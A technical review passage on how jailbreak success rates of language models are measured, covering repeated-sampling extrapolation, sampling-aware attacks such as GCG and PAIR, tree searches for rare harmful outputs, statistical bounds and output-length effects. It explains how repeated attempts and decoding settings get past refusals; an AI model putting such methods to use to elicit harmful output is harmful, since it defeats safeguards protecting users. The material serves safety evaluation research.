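$$E\big[(1-p)^n\big] = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+n)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+n)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+n)}$$

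B is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. The expected any-of-n rate is 1 minus this expression. For large n, the last fraction is close to n^(−α), which gives

$$\text{any-of-}n \approx 1 - C\,n^{-\alpha}, \qquad C = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}$$

The share of requests that survive n attempts follows a power law. Most of these requests have p below about 1/n, and if p follows a Beta distribution, the share of requests with p that low is roughly proportional to (1/n)^α. Similarly, the all-of-k rate eventually falls in proportion to k^(−β), because it depends on how many requests have p close to 1.

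The next table applies the exact formula to four invented benchmarks, all with a per-response rate of 1%.

| How p varies across requests | Any-of-10 | Any-of-100 | Any-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every request | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| Beta, α = 1, β = 99 | 9.2% | 50% | 91% |
| Beta, α = 0.1, β = 9.9 | 7.0% | 22% | 37% |
| 1% always succeed, 99% never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Feng and colleagues make n attempts on each request, count the successes, and choose the α and β that make those counts most likely. This treats zero successes in 100 attempts as evidence that p is small, without assuming it is zero. To predict the share of requests for which all N attempts fail, they multiply the measured share at n attempts by (n/N)^α. For example, if all 100 attempts fail for 20% of requests and α is 0.5, they predict that all 1,000 attempts would fail for 6.3%.

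They tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges, for 12 combinations. To measure the true rates, they made 10,000 attempts per request in each combination, at temperature 1 and with output limits of 300 tokens for Llama and 500 for GPT-4.1-mini. Predictions of the any-of-1,000 rate from 100 attempts per request were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple approach. (The paper's introduction gives the error as 1.25, but the 12 individual errors average 1.66.) In the largest error, the method predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. Most of the other errors were also underestimates.

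When the total number of responses is limited, testing more requests with fewer attempts on each can reduce error. With about 8,000 responses in total, twenty attempts on each of 40 requests gave an average error of 3.46 points, while ten attempts on each of 80 requests gave 2.98. Using five attempts on each of 159 requests raised the error again, to 3.42.

In one of their comparisons, the ranking of two attacks reverses as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM had a higher single-attempt ASR than the random spelling changes of Hughes and colleagues. By 15 attempts the spelling changes were ahead, and at 1,000 attempts they led by 92.6% to 75.2%. The fitted distributions imply single-attempt rates of about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for the spelling changes, but α is lower for ADV-LLM, at 0.16 compared with 0.37. These values mean that ADV-LLM succeeds easily on some requests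 and almost never on many others, so repetition helps it less.

A higher α therefore means that repeated attempts succeed sooner. In one passage, Feng and colleagues write that risk grows rapidly when α is small, but their own formula contradicts this. If 20% of requests have not produced a successful jailbreak after 100 attempts, reducing that share to 5% takes 400 attempts in total when α is 1 and 102,400 when α is 0.2.

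The prediction is accurate only if the assumed distribution fits. The Beta distribution passed statistical tests in nine of the 12 combinations. Feng and colleagues say that in the other three, the fit was borderline or too many requests had a p near 0 or 1. A Beta distribution also implies that every request eventually succeeds, though a filter might block some requests every time. If a share π of the requests can never succeed, the any-of-n rate levels off at 1 − π. Feng and colleagues provide a formula for this case, but a tester with 100 responses per request will struggle to tell p = 0 from p = 0.00001. Those two values lead to very different predictions for a million attempts.

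#### Is it really a power law?

Hughes and colleagues had already fitted an approximate power law to their results. They used it to predict the ASR at 10,000 text attempts from the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 points. Biroli disputes that any fixed power law holds, and proposes that the logarithm of a request's success rate follows a bell curve. Under that assumption, fewer requests have success rates extremely close to zero than under a Beta distribution, and the exponent keeps growing with the number of attempts instead of staying at α.

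To test this, Biroli fitted both statistical models to 100 altered versions of each of 400 requests, then predicted the share of requests that would survive up to 10,000 versions. The test used two small Qwen language models and altered the prompts mainly by adding random noise to the numbers that represent them inside the model. Biroli's formula missed the surviving share by a factor of about 1.2 on both Qwen models, while the Beta model missed it by about 1.7 on the smaller one and nearly 2 on the larger. Biroli's formula also did better with a stricter judge.

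This matters less for an ASR than for an estimate of how many attempts the hardest requests will take. On the smaller model, the two formulas were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and diverged only when fewer than one request in 1,000 had yet to succeed. At that point, the difference between an ASR of 99.9% and 99.95% matters little to most readers of a benchmark.

The size of the benchmark also limits this kind of extrapolation. With only 400 requests, the hardest one eventually accounts for nearly all the remaining failures, and the failure share then falls exponentially. Biroli argues that this explains an exponential pattern that other researchers reported as a property of the models.

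### Sampling after an attack

Many attacks spend a great deal of computing power on finding a good prompt and then test it with a single greedy response. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, asked whether attackers would do better to spend less on the prompt and generate more responses. (Beyer also led the position paper on greedy decoding discussed earlier.)

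The researchers ran five attacks (GCG, REINFORCE-GCG, AutoDAN, BEAST and PAIR) on the first 100 HarmBench requests. They tested Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a Llama 3 8B protected by the circuit breakers defence, and a Llama 2 7B trained to return to refusing after it has started to comply. They saved the prompt from every step of each attack and sampled many responses to it at temperature 0.7. They scored each response from 0 to 1 with a StrongREJECT judge and counted scores above 0.5 as harmful. Because they had responses for every step, they could work out afterwards what an attacker would have achieved by stopping early and sampling more.

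At equal compute, sampling raised the ASR by up to 37 percentage points over the standard version with one greedy response. Attackers could also match the standard version's results with as little as a hundredth of the compute. Sampling is efficient because one step of improving the prompt takes as much compute as generating between 35 and 392 responses of 256 tokens, depending on the attack. In GCG's usual setup, the single final response uses less than 0.01% of the total compute. Taking all the samples at the end worked about as well as spreading them over the steps.

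Equal compute makes this a fair comparison between two ways of using an attacker's resources. But it compares a greedy ASR with an any-of-n rate, so the 37 points don't mean that the prompts became more effective. The gain comes from having many attempts, not from replacing greedy decoding with sampling. Across all the experiments, 16.4% of greedy responses were harmful, compared with 14.1% of single sampled responses, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.063).

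The next table gives the share of requests that succeeded with one sampled response and with 50.

| Attack | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | Llama 2 7B, further trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 61% → 96% | 71% → 96% | 1% → 8% | 1% → 4% |
| BEAST | 9% → 27% | 21% → 52% | 1% → 3% | 0% → 4% |
| PAIR | 18% → 44% | 12% → 36% | 1% → 5% | 2% → 12% |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 37% → 84% | 37% → 68% | 4% → 13% | 12% → 54% |
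| GCG | 25% → 73% | 32% → 65% | 3% → 12% | 6% → 37% |

Under GCG, Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 with one response per request (25% against 32% attack success) but less safe with 50 (73% against 65%). Beyer and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's tendency to produce rare but severe responses. Gemma has more requests for which p, the chance that a single response succeeds, is small but not negligible. If all 100 requests had the same 25% chance, nearly all would succeed within 50 responses, so p clearly varies widely between requests for both models.

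The gaps are only seven and eight requests, so another set of 100 requests might not produce the same reversal. The REINFORCE-GCG results give the reversal some support, since the two models tied at 37% with one response and Gemma was 16 points worse with 50. But under BEAST, Llama 3.1 was less safe at both response counts.

The last column is more worrying for anyone who relies on single responses. The further trained Llama 2 gave harmful responses to 12% of requests under REINFORCE-GCG when sampled once, which might look like a moderately successful defence. But within 50 responses, more than half of the requests had produced a harmful one. The circuit-breaker model was much more resistant, with no attack succeeding on more than 13% of requests.

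The number of samples can also reverse the ranking of two versions of one attack. In a separate comparison on Llama 3.1, Beyer and colleagues ran GCG with its usual "affirmative" objective and with a new "entropy" objective. The affirmative version had the higher success rate with one response (37% versus 29%), but the entropy version had the higher rate with 50 responses (84% versus 79%).

#### Three clusters of harm scores

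The harm scores fell roughly into three groups: refusals below 0.1, compliant but incomplete or irrelevant responses at about 0.3 to 0.5, and harmful responses above 0.5. In some cases only two of these groups were visible. The success threshold of 0.5 is at the upper edge of the middle group, so lowering it to 0.3 would count many unhelpful responses as jailbreaks.

The clusters mostly kept their positions as the attacks progressed. GCG reduced the number of refusals, but the share of non-refusals that were seriously harmful hardly changed, except on the further trained Llama 2. REINFORCE-GCG had a similar effect, which surprised Beyer and colleagues because that attack uses a judge's harm ratings. For most of these models, then, attacks seem to raise p by getting the model past a refusal, with little effect on whether the rest of the response is useful to the attacker.

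Some attacks barely improved their prompts. When Beyer and colleagues sampled the same number of responses to each step's prompt, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR got consistently better results from later prompts than from the first. PAIR normally takes a response at every step, so some of its reported success comes from having about 20 attempts. To separate the effect of better prompts from that of repeated attempts, a tester needs to know how often the starting prompt succeeds with the same number of responses.

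#### The temperature curve

Beyer and colleagues also sampled 1,000 responses to each request without an attack, at different temperatures. For Llama 3.1, the any-of-1,000 rate peaked near temperature 1 and dropped sharply above it as the responses became incoherent. Lower temperatures produced more repetitive responses and more standard refusals.

At temperatures 0.7 and 1.0, the model had the same success rate with one response and with ten, but not with more:

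| Llama 3.1 8B, plain requests | 1 response | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 12% | 31% | 44% | 61% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 12% | 31% | 56% | 71% |

A tester who sampled once would conclude that the choice between these temperatures doesn't matter. One possible explanation is that a higher temperature moves success probabilities towards one half, as described in the previous section. Requests that almost always succeed then become slightly less likely to succeed, those that almost never succeed become slightly more likely to, and the average can stay the same. After 100 attempts, only the increases matter, because the easy requests have already succeeded.

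The effect of a temperature change on a small p is hard to calculate. Biroli tested one rule for estimating it on 100 requests and found that the rule exaggerated the effect of both raising and lowering the temperature. Because temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T before rescaling, the rule assumes that a rare harmful response with probability p at temperature 1 has a probability of about p^(1/T) at temperature T. A chance of 0.1% would then become about 3% at temperature 2. A version of the rule in which only part of a model's resistance depends on temperature cut the error by a factor of 3.7 to 7.5.

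### A changed budget that reversed a ranking

Published attacks differ widely in how many responses they use per request. A survey by Beyer and colleagues lists one for GCG, up to 90 for PAIR and up to 10,000 for the method of Hughes and colleagues. Comparing these attacks' published ASRs therefore means comparing any-of-n rates with very different values of n.

Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of attempts per request for two attacks on Vicuna-7B, using 50 requests and their StrongREJECT-style judge. With one response per request, the DeepInception attack succeeded on 32%. A rewriting attack, which rephrases the request over several rounds, succeeded on 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. They then gave DeepInception five responses per request and rewriting one search of up to five rounds. DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%, so a 32-point lead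 for rewriting became a 50-point lead for DeepInception.

The second comparison limits both attacks to five responses and also cuts rewriting from five starting points to one. Each revision builds on the previous one, so a single search may explore a narrower range of prompts than five separate searches. Rewriting also calls a model to rephrase and evaluate prompts, so equal response limits don't mean equal compute. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge all this. They also ran each setup only once.

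The any-of-n formula gives a rough check on whether extra attempts could account for the difference. If one rewriting search succeeds on 16% of requests, five independent searches should succeed on at most 58%, which is close to the observed 64% (a gap of three requests). If one DeepInception response succeeds 32% of the time, five should succeed on at most 85% of requests, well above the observed 66%. The number of attempts could explain most of the reversal, but this calculation can't rule out an effect of the lost starting points. Running rewriting with five starting points and one round each would help separate the two effects.

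### Whose risk any-of-n measures

The any-of-n rate is the right measure when the attacker is determined and can automate the attempts, which needn't be expensive. Hughes and colleagues tried up to 100 altered prompts per request on GPT-4o and succeeded on half the requests, at a cost they put at $9.

However, such an attacker also has to recognise the successful response. This is easy for abusive text but harder for technical instructions, because someone who needs the model's help may also be unable to tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one. An any-of-n rate assumes that the attacker can identify a success as well as the judge can. It also assumes that the attacker gets all n attempts, which may not be true if the provider suspends accounts that keep sending harmful requests. If the judge sometimes flags harmless responses, more attempts also mean more chances for a false positive.

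The any-of-n rate greatly overstates how often a user who asks once gets a harmful response. Under GCG, a single sampled response from Gemma was harmful for 25% of requests, but the any-of-50 rate was 73%, almost three times as high. A user who regenerates a refused response twice faces the any-of-3 rate, which may be much closer to 25% than to 73%. There is also no natural choice of n. Every request with p above zero eventually succeeds, so a large enough n can make almost any model look unsafe.

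Feng and colleagues distinguish one person who keeps trying the same request from a stream of attempts at randomly chosen requests. A company with many users faces the second case. Each attempt in the stream succeeds with the average probability m, so the chance of at least one harmful response in n attempts is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ, however p varies across requests. In the invented benchmark with α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, the average is 1%. If 100 people each try one randomly chosen request, the chance that at least one gets a harmful response is 63%, compared with 22% if one person tries a single randomly chosen request 100 times.

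Harmless messages in the stream have little effect on this risk. If one message in ten is a harmful request, 1,000 messages carry roughly the same risk as 100 harmful requests. A service that receives a million harmful requests will almost certainly produce at least one harmful response at any realistic p, so the expected number of harmful responses is more informative. At a per-response rate of 1%, that number is 10,000.

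## Harmful outputs that ordinary sampling rarely finds

A model can give a hundred harmless responses to a request and a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, looked for such cases by sampling 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests at temperature 1, without jailbreak prompts. They also took one greedy response per request. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful response:

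| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Few testers can generate three million responses per model, so researchers have developed ways to study rare harmful outputs with less computation. Some estimate the probability of a harmful response, while others only show that one exists.

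### Total probability and single responses

The probability p that a sampled response is harmful is the sum of the probabilities of every harmful response the model could give. The probability of each response is the product of its token probabilities, which is tiny for a long response. If every token in a 200-token response has a probability of 0.9, that exact response has a probability of about one in 1.4 billion.

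A request could therefore have a p of 5% even if no single harmful response has a probability above one in a billion, because a harmful answer can be worded in so many ways. If the model had only one possible harmful response, with a probability of one in a billion, p would be one in a billion too. Finding a harmful response shows only that p is at least that response's probability, which is usually a very weak lower bound.

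Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, a paper published at the MLSys 2026 conference, study the existence question. Their "jailbreak oracle problem" takes a model, a prompt, a decoding method, a judge J and a likelihood threshold τ, and asks whether there is a response r such that

$$\Pr(r) \ge \tau(|r|) \quad \text{and} \quad J(r) = 1$$

where |r| is the response's length in tokens. Under greedy decoding the answer is easy to find, because there is only one response to check. Under sampling, the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length.

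A fixed threshold would rule out nearly all long responses, so Lin and colleagues lower it as the response gets longer. They set τ(n) = ε × L(n), where L(n) is the average probability of the first n tokens of a sampled response, estimated from harmless prompts. The tester chooses ε, which defaults to 10⁻⁴.

The threshold compares a harmful response with a typical response of the same length, which may be very improbable. If L(n) is one in a billion, this default sets the threshold at one in 10 trillion. Other harmful responses could still make p much larger than that, so ε alone doesn't determine how often a user would get a harmful answer. The definition therefore doesn't support Lin and colleagues' description of the default as covering jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 responses.

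### Searching the tree of continuations

The possible responses to a prompt form a tree, in which each partial response branches into the tokens that could come next. Lin and colleagues' tool, BOA, first samples ten responses in the ordinary way. If none is harmful, it explores the tree, prioritizing branches that a judge model rates as promising and dropping those below the threshold. It stops when it finds a harmful response, runs out of branches or reaches a limit of ten minutes per prompt.

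The researchers ran BOA on 128 harmful requests and compared it with ordinary sampling that used the same number of tokens. The largest difference was on Llama 3.1 8B, where sampling found a harmful response for 11.7% of requests and BOA for 24.2%. On Qwen 3 8B the figures were 14.1% and 21.1%. On the other six models, BOA succeeded on only three to five more of the 128 requests than sampling did.

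Lin and colleagues also tested prompts that existing attacks had optimised. The attack combining AdvPrefix with GCG had a success rate against Llama 3.1 of 25.00% with greedy decoding and 39.06% with BOA. TAP's success rate against Qwen 3 was 13.28% with greedy decoding and 46.88% with BOA. They conclude that greedy testing severely underestimates these attacks.

The results show that many prompts that failed under greedy decoding could still elicit a harmful response. But the test compared one attempt with a long search and had no ordinary sampling baseline. Some of the increase probably comes from having more attempts, as with the any-of-n rates in the previous section.

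BOA initially found no harmful responses from a model defended with latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave safely while its internal activations are disturbed. Switching to top-k sampling with k = 5 raised BOA's success rate to 2.34%, or three of 128 requests.

Failures are harder to interpret than successes because many searches run out of time. On Llama 3.1 8B, BOA found a harmful response for 31 of the 128 requests, timed out on 89, and finished searching without finding one for only eight. The discovery rate for this model also depends on ε, rising from 12.50% at ε = 1 to 24.22% at 10⁻⁴ and 31.25% at 10⁻⁸. A tester who reports this rate therefore needs to give both ε and the time limit.

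### Why top-k and top-p expose different weaknesses

BOA's discovery rate on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 24.22% under the model's default settings (top-p with p = 0.9 and a temperature of 0.6) to over 90% under top-k, whether k was 5, 10 or 20. Top-p and top-k differ most when a model puts most of its probability on a few tokens.

Suppose a refusing token has a probability of 96% and the next four candidates have 1% each, and one of those four begins a compliant answer. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps only the refusing token, so the compliant opening becomes impossible. Top-k sampling with k = 5 keeps all five tokens, so the compliant opening still has a 1% chance. A search under top-p therefore tests whether refusing tokens have nearly all the probability at each step, while a search under top-k tests whether a harmful continuation can be built from the k highest-ranked tokens, even if some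 of them are very unlikely.

The 90% figure suggests that the model appears safe under top-p partly because top-p removes unlikely tokens. It doesn't mean that users who sample with top-k would get harmful responses to 90% of requests, since each request may have a very small p.

Lin and colleagues found 30 requests on which BOA failed under the default settings but succeeded under every alternative they tried. They suggest that safety training may have overfitted to the default settings. A simpler explanation is that the defaults leave fewer tokens to choose from. Suppose the likeliest token has a probability of 70% and thirty others have 1% each. A temperature of 0.6 raises the likeliest token to 97.5%, so top-p with p = 0.9 removes all the others. At temperature 1, even the stricter p = 0.8 keeps ten of them. The defaults could therefore exclude more harmful outputs even if safety training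 had not overfitted to them.

### Generating fewer but more varied responses

Ordinary sampling often produces the same refusal in different words. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, try to avoid this with Progressive Diverse Population Sampling (PDPS). It starts 1,024 responses to a prompt but generates only the first 64 tokens of each. It then selects a smaller group that differ widely in meaning and aren't too improbable, extends those, and repeats the process until 16 or 64 full responses remain. The selection doesn't use a judge. It relies on harmful answers differing in meaning from refusals, so that a varied group is likely to include both.

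Hajra and colleagues tested PDPS on four models and four benchmarks, using 100 requests from each benchmark. The table gives the average share of requests with at least one harmful response:

| Final responses per request | Ordinary sampling | PDPS |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 45% | 83% |
| 64 | 70% | 96% |

This comparison favors PDPS because it doesn't count the partial responses that the method discards. Under the published settings, the 64-response version can generate up to 106,496 tokens per request, the equivalent of 208 full responses of 512 tokens. The 16-response version can generate the equivalent of up to 184. A fairer test would give ordinary sampling about 200 responses.

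The comparison with 1,024 full responses is more informative. The 64-response version of PDPS achieved at least 97% of the full responses' success rate on every combination of model and benchmark, and it took 8% to 29% as long in timing tests on two of the models.

PDPS helps less when harmful responses are common or extremely rare. On Qwen3-32B, PDPS with 64 final responses succeeded on 43% of requests, while ordinary sampling succeeded on 15% with 64 responses and 56% with 1,024. With an added short phrase that encourages compliance, PDPS reached 100% and ordinary sampling 99%, each with 64 responses, while greedy decoding reached 64%.

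The high success rates also depend on the test setup. Hajra and colleagues report that with 1,024 ordinary samples from Qwen 2.5 7B, they found a harmful response for 98% to 100% of requests, depending on the benchmark. Angell and colleagues found a harmful response for only 63.9% of requests after 10,000 samples from the same model. The two studies used different requests and judges, and Hajra and colleagues added a fixed random suffix to every prompt. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

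PDPS can't be used to estimate p because it selects for unusual responses. If 20 of its 64 final responses are harmful, an ordinary user's risk may be far below 20/64. But the harmful responses it finds are useful for repairing a model. Hajra and colleagues further trained one model to avoid harmful responses, using examples found by either PDPS or ordinary sampling. The share of requests on which the model gave at least one harmful response in 64 fell from 75% to 24% with the PDPS examples, and to 36% with those from ordinary sampling.

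### What a successful search proves

If the judge is right, a search that finds a harmful response proves that the model can produce it under the tested settings, but not that users will encounter it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that optimising for a behaviour can turn up cases too rare ever to occur in practice. Lin and colleagues write on their conference poster that success proves a jailbreak, while failure gives "coverage, not safety".

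The existence of a harmful output matters more when the attacker has a copy of the model, because they can search for it themselves. Someone using a chatbot through a website can only request responses, so their chances of getting one depend on p, the probability that a single response is harmful, and the number of attempts.

A tree search can also put bounds on p if it adds up probabilities instead of stopping at the first harmful response. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explores the most likely branches first and keeps a running total. Suppose the harmful responses completed so far have a combined probability of 2%, and the harmless ones 70%. The unexplored 28% could be entirely harmless or entirely harmful, so p must be between 2% and 30%. These bounds are certain, given the judge's decisions, and they narrow as the search continues.

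Wadhwa and colleagues tested this on privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic text rather than jailbreaks. With the same budget, their method proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling-based method. It would be harder to apply to long jailbreak responses, because their probability is spread over so many wordings that the method might leave a large share unexplored.

### What zero harmful responses can show

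A tester who samples n responses and finds none harmful can still put an upper limit on p. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of n harmless responses in a row, falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Any larger p would have produced a harmful response at least 95% of the time.

| Harmless responses in a row | 95% upper bound on p |
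|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

After 100 harmless responses, the probability p that any one response is harmful could still be about 3%. At that value, a run of 100 responses has a 5% chance of being entirely harmless, so the next 100 have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful response. The true p may be far lower or even zero, but the first 100 responses are too few to rule this risk out.

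A tester learns almost nothing about p from one harmless sampled response. A harmless greedy response doesn't even support the 95% bound in the first row, because it isn't a random draw from the responses users receive.

A whole benchmark gives a tighter bound on the average rate of harmful responses. If 100 requests each produce 100 harmless responses, or 10,000 in total, the 95% upper bound on the average per-response rate is about 0.03%. But the average could be 0.03% even if one request had a rate of 3% and the other 99 had a rate of zero. A user who sent that one request 100 times would have a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful response.

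*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) uses the more general Clopper–Pearson bound, which works for any number of harmful responses. If one of 100 sampled responses is harmful, the 95% upper bound on p is 4.7%.

They also provide a bound for judges that score harm from 0 to 1. For any score x, the probability that a response scores above x is, with confidence 1 − α, at most

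$$\text{observed share above } x + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

With 100 responses and 95% confidence, the second term is 12 percentage points. If no response scores above x, this bound is 12%, compared with 3% from the simpler formula. It is looser because it holds for every x at once, so the tester doesn't have to choose a threshold in advance.

Scholten and colleagues applied these ideas to 100 harmful requests and three small models. They found that greedy decoding understated harm compared with sampling, as the threshold account predicts for plain requests.

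All these bounds apply only to the exact prompt and settings tested. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective as jailbreaks. The rewording often changed the estimated p by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated p was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the rewording that raised it most. A typical rewording would have a smaller effect. But a tester who found no harmful responses in 10,000 attempts with the original wording would have learned little about how the model responds to users who word the same request differently.

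### Estimating rare harm from small samples

If p is one in 10,000, a tester who samples 500 responses has a 95% chance of seeing nothing harmful. Angell and colleagues make such a p measurable by sampling from an altered copy of the model that complies more often, then correcting for the alteration. This is a standard statistical technique called importance sampling. With k responses x₁ to x_k from the altered copy, the estimate is

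$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. For instance, if half the altered copy's responses are harmful and each is 5,000 times likelier from the copy than from the original, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues report that their method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and that 500 responses were enough to estimate a p of around one in 10,000. They checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is too few to confirm values of p much below one in 10,000. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

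A company also needs to know about requests it hasn't tested. Jones and colleagues use a small sample of requests to forecast the highest p in a much larger set. The method of Feng and colleagues, in the previous section, instead predicts the result of more attempts at the same requests.

The forecast relies on how the highest p grows with the number of requests. If we write the highest p as a power of ten, the exponent tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the highest p is 10⁻⁸ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² among 10,000 requests and 10⁻¹ among 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values.

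They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 requests per substance. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was a factor of about 50. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the highest values.

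Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which requires no sampling to calculate. This leaves out every other way of giving the same information, so it can greatly understate p. In a smaller test that sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, forecasts of when the highest p would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of getting at least one harmful output from n requests, each sampled once. They found that this chance can be high even if no single request is likely to produce one.

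The forecasts assume that future requests will come from the same population as the tested ones, which would not be true if attackers adapt to a model's refusals. Angell and colleagues tested a related forecast using their own estimates of p, and found that they could use 30% of their reworded requests to reliably predict the worst cases among the other 70%. However, they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups, which makes prediction easier than it would be for new requests.

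## Output limits and truncated responses

Sampling thousands of responses doesn't correct the error caused by cutting each one off too early. Whether a short output limit raises or lowers the ASR depends on the judge. It can raise the ASR by cutting off refusals if the judge matches refusal phrases, or lower it by cutting off harmful content if the judge checks for that content.

### Four responses under three limits

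Suppose a model gives four kinds of response, all of which end naturally before token 512. The table shows which ones each judge counts as successes when the tester limits the output to 50, 150 or 512 tokens.

| Response | Phrase matching, 50 | 150 | 512 | Content judge, 50 | 150 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses throughout | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Agrees, then refuses at token 100 | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
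| Complies, with harmful detail from token 200 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Refuses, then complies from token 120 | no | no | no | no | borderline | yes |
| ASR if all four are equally common | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 0% or 25% | 50% |

Only the last two responses are harmful when complete, so the true ASR is 50%. The content judge starts at 0% and reaches the true rate at 512 tokens. Phrase matching settles at 25% because the fourth response opens with a refusal and therefore counts as a failed attack at every limit.

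At 50 tokens, phrase matching also gives 50%, but only because two errors cancel out. It wrongly counts the response that is about to refuse as a success and misses the one that is about to comply. A tester who compared only the totals might conclude that 50 tokens is the best limit for this judge.

The general rule is simple. For each response, let r be the position of the first refusal phrase and h the position by which the response contains enough harmful content to satisfy the content judge. If either never occurs, its position is infinite. With an output limit of L tokens,

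$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{phrase}}(L) = \Pr(r > L), \qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{content}}(L) = \Pr(h \le L)$$

As L grows, the first can only fall and the second can only rise, until both level off. Raising L further then no longer changes the ASR, but the ASR can still be wrong, as it is with phrase matching in the table.

Real judges can deviate from this rule. A phrase matcher that checks only the first few words gives much the same ASR at any output limit, and it would always count the second response as a success. A content judge might change its verdict if a harmful answer ends with a retraction.

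The value of h also depends on how much the judge requires. Mazeika and colleagues count a response as a success if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if, for example, the code it wrote doesn't work. An attempt may become clear within a few dozen tokens. But for requests to reproduce copyrighted text, their judge requires the text itself, so the output limit has to leave room for it.

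A judge that rates quality usually needs more text. Under the StrongREJECT instructions, a complete answer rated 4 for both specificity and convincingness scores 0.75. If the output stops during the introduction and is rated 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, it scores 0.375, below the usual success threshold of 0.5.

### Why HarmBench chose 512 tokens

The 512-token limit dates from 2024, when Mazeika and colleagues compared the methods of earlier jailbreak papers. They found at least nine different evaluation setups, with no standard output length, and concluded that comparing ASRs across those papers was practically meaningless. The ASR changes of up to 30% mentioned earlier occurred when the judge used refusal-phrase matching.

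They replaced phrase matching with a trained classifier that is less sensitive to output length, and they set the limit at 512 tokens so that the ASR would converge. The 30% figure therefore describes the older judges and isn't an estimate of the error a content judge would make today.

However, some researchers still use phrase matching. *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (2026) bases its ASR on phrase matching and separately reports a severity rating from a GPT judge. The 2024 warning still applies to such ASRs.

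*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) uses both phrase matching and a GPT-4o content judge. Reporting both is more informative, but readers need to know the output limit to interpret the gap between them. In the table above, phrase matching gives the higher ASR at 50 tokens and the content judge does at 512, even though the underlying responses are the same.

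### Whether 512 tokens is still enough

Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, compared ASRs at output limits of 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. They tested 15 openly available models, with 270 million to 120 billion parameters, on 1,004 harmful requests, using greedy decoding and a language model as the content judge. The average ASR varied only a little and was highest at 2,048 tokens, the limit they chose for their main experiments.

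An output limit of 512 tokens therefore seems to have been enough, on average across these models, for a judge that only decides whether a response is harmful. But the average could hide larger changes on individual models, including changes in opposite directions.

Surprisingly, the ASR was lower at 4,096 tokens than at 2,048. Under greedy decoding, the longer output should begin with the entire shorter one and so contain all of its harmful content. Either the judge scored some of the longer texts differently, perhaps because they ended in warnings or repetition, or the outputs varied slightly between runs.

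Six of the 15 models are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. With a limit of 256 tokens, many of their outputs would probably have stopped before the answer began. If the judge had seen only final answers, we would expect the average to drop clearly at that limit. It did not, which suggests that the judge also saw the reasoning, or that the models reasoned only briefly about these requests.

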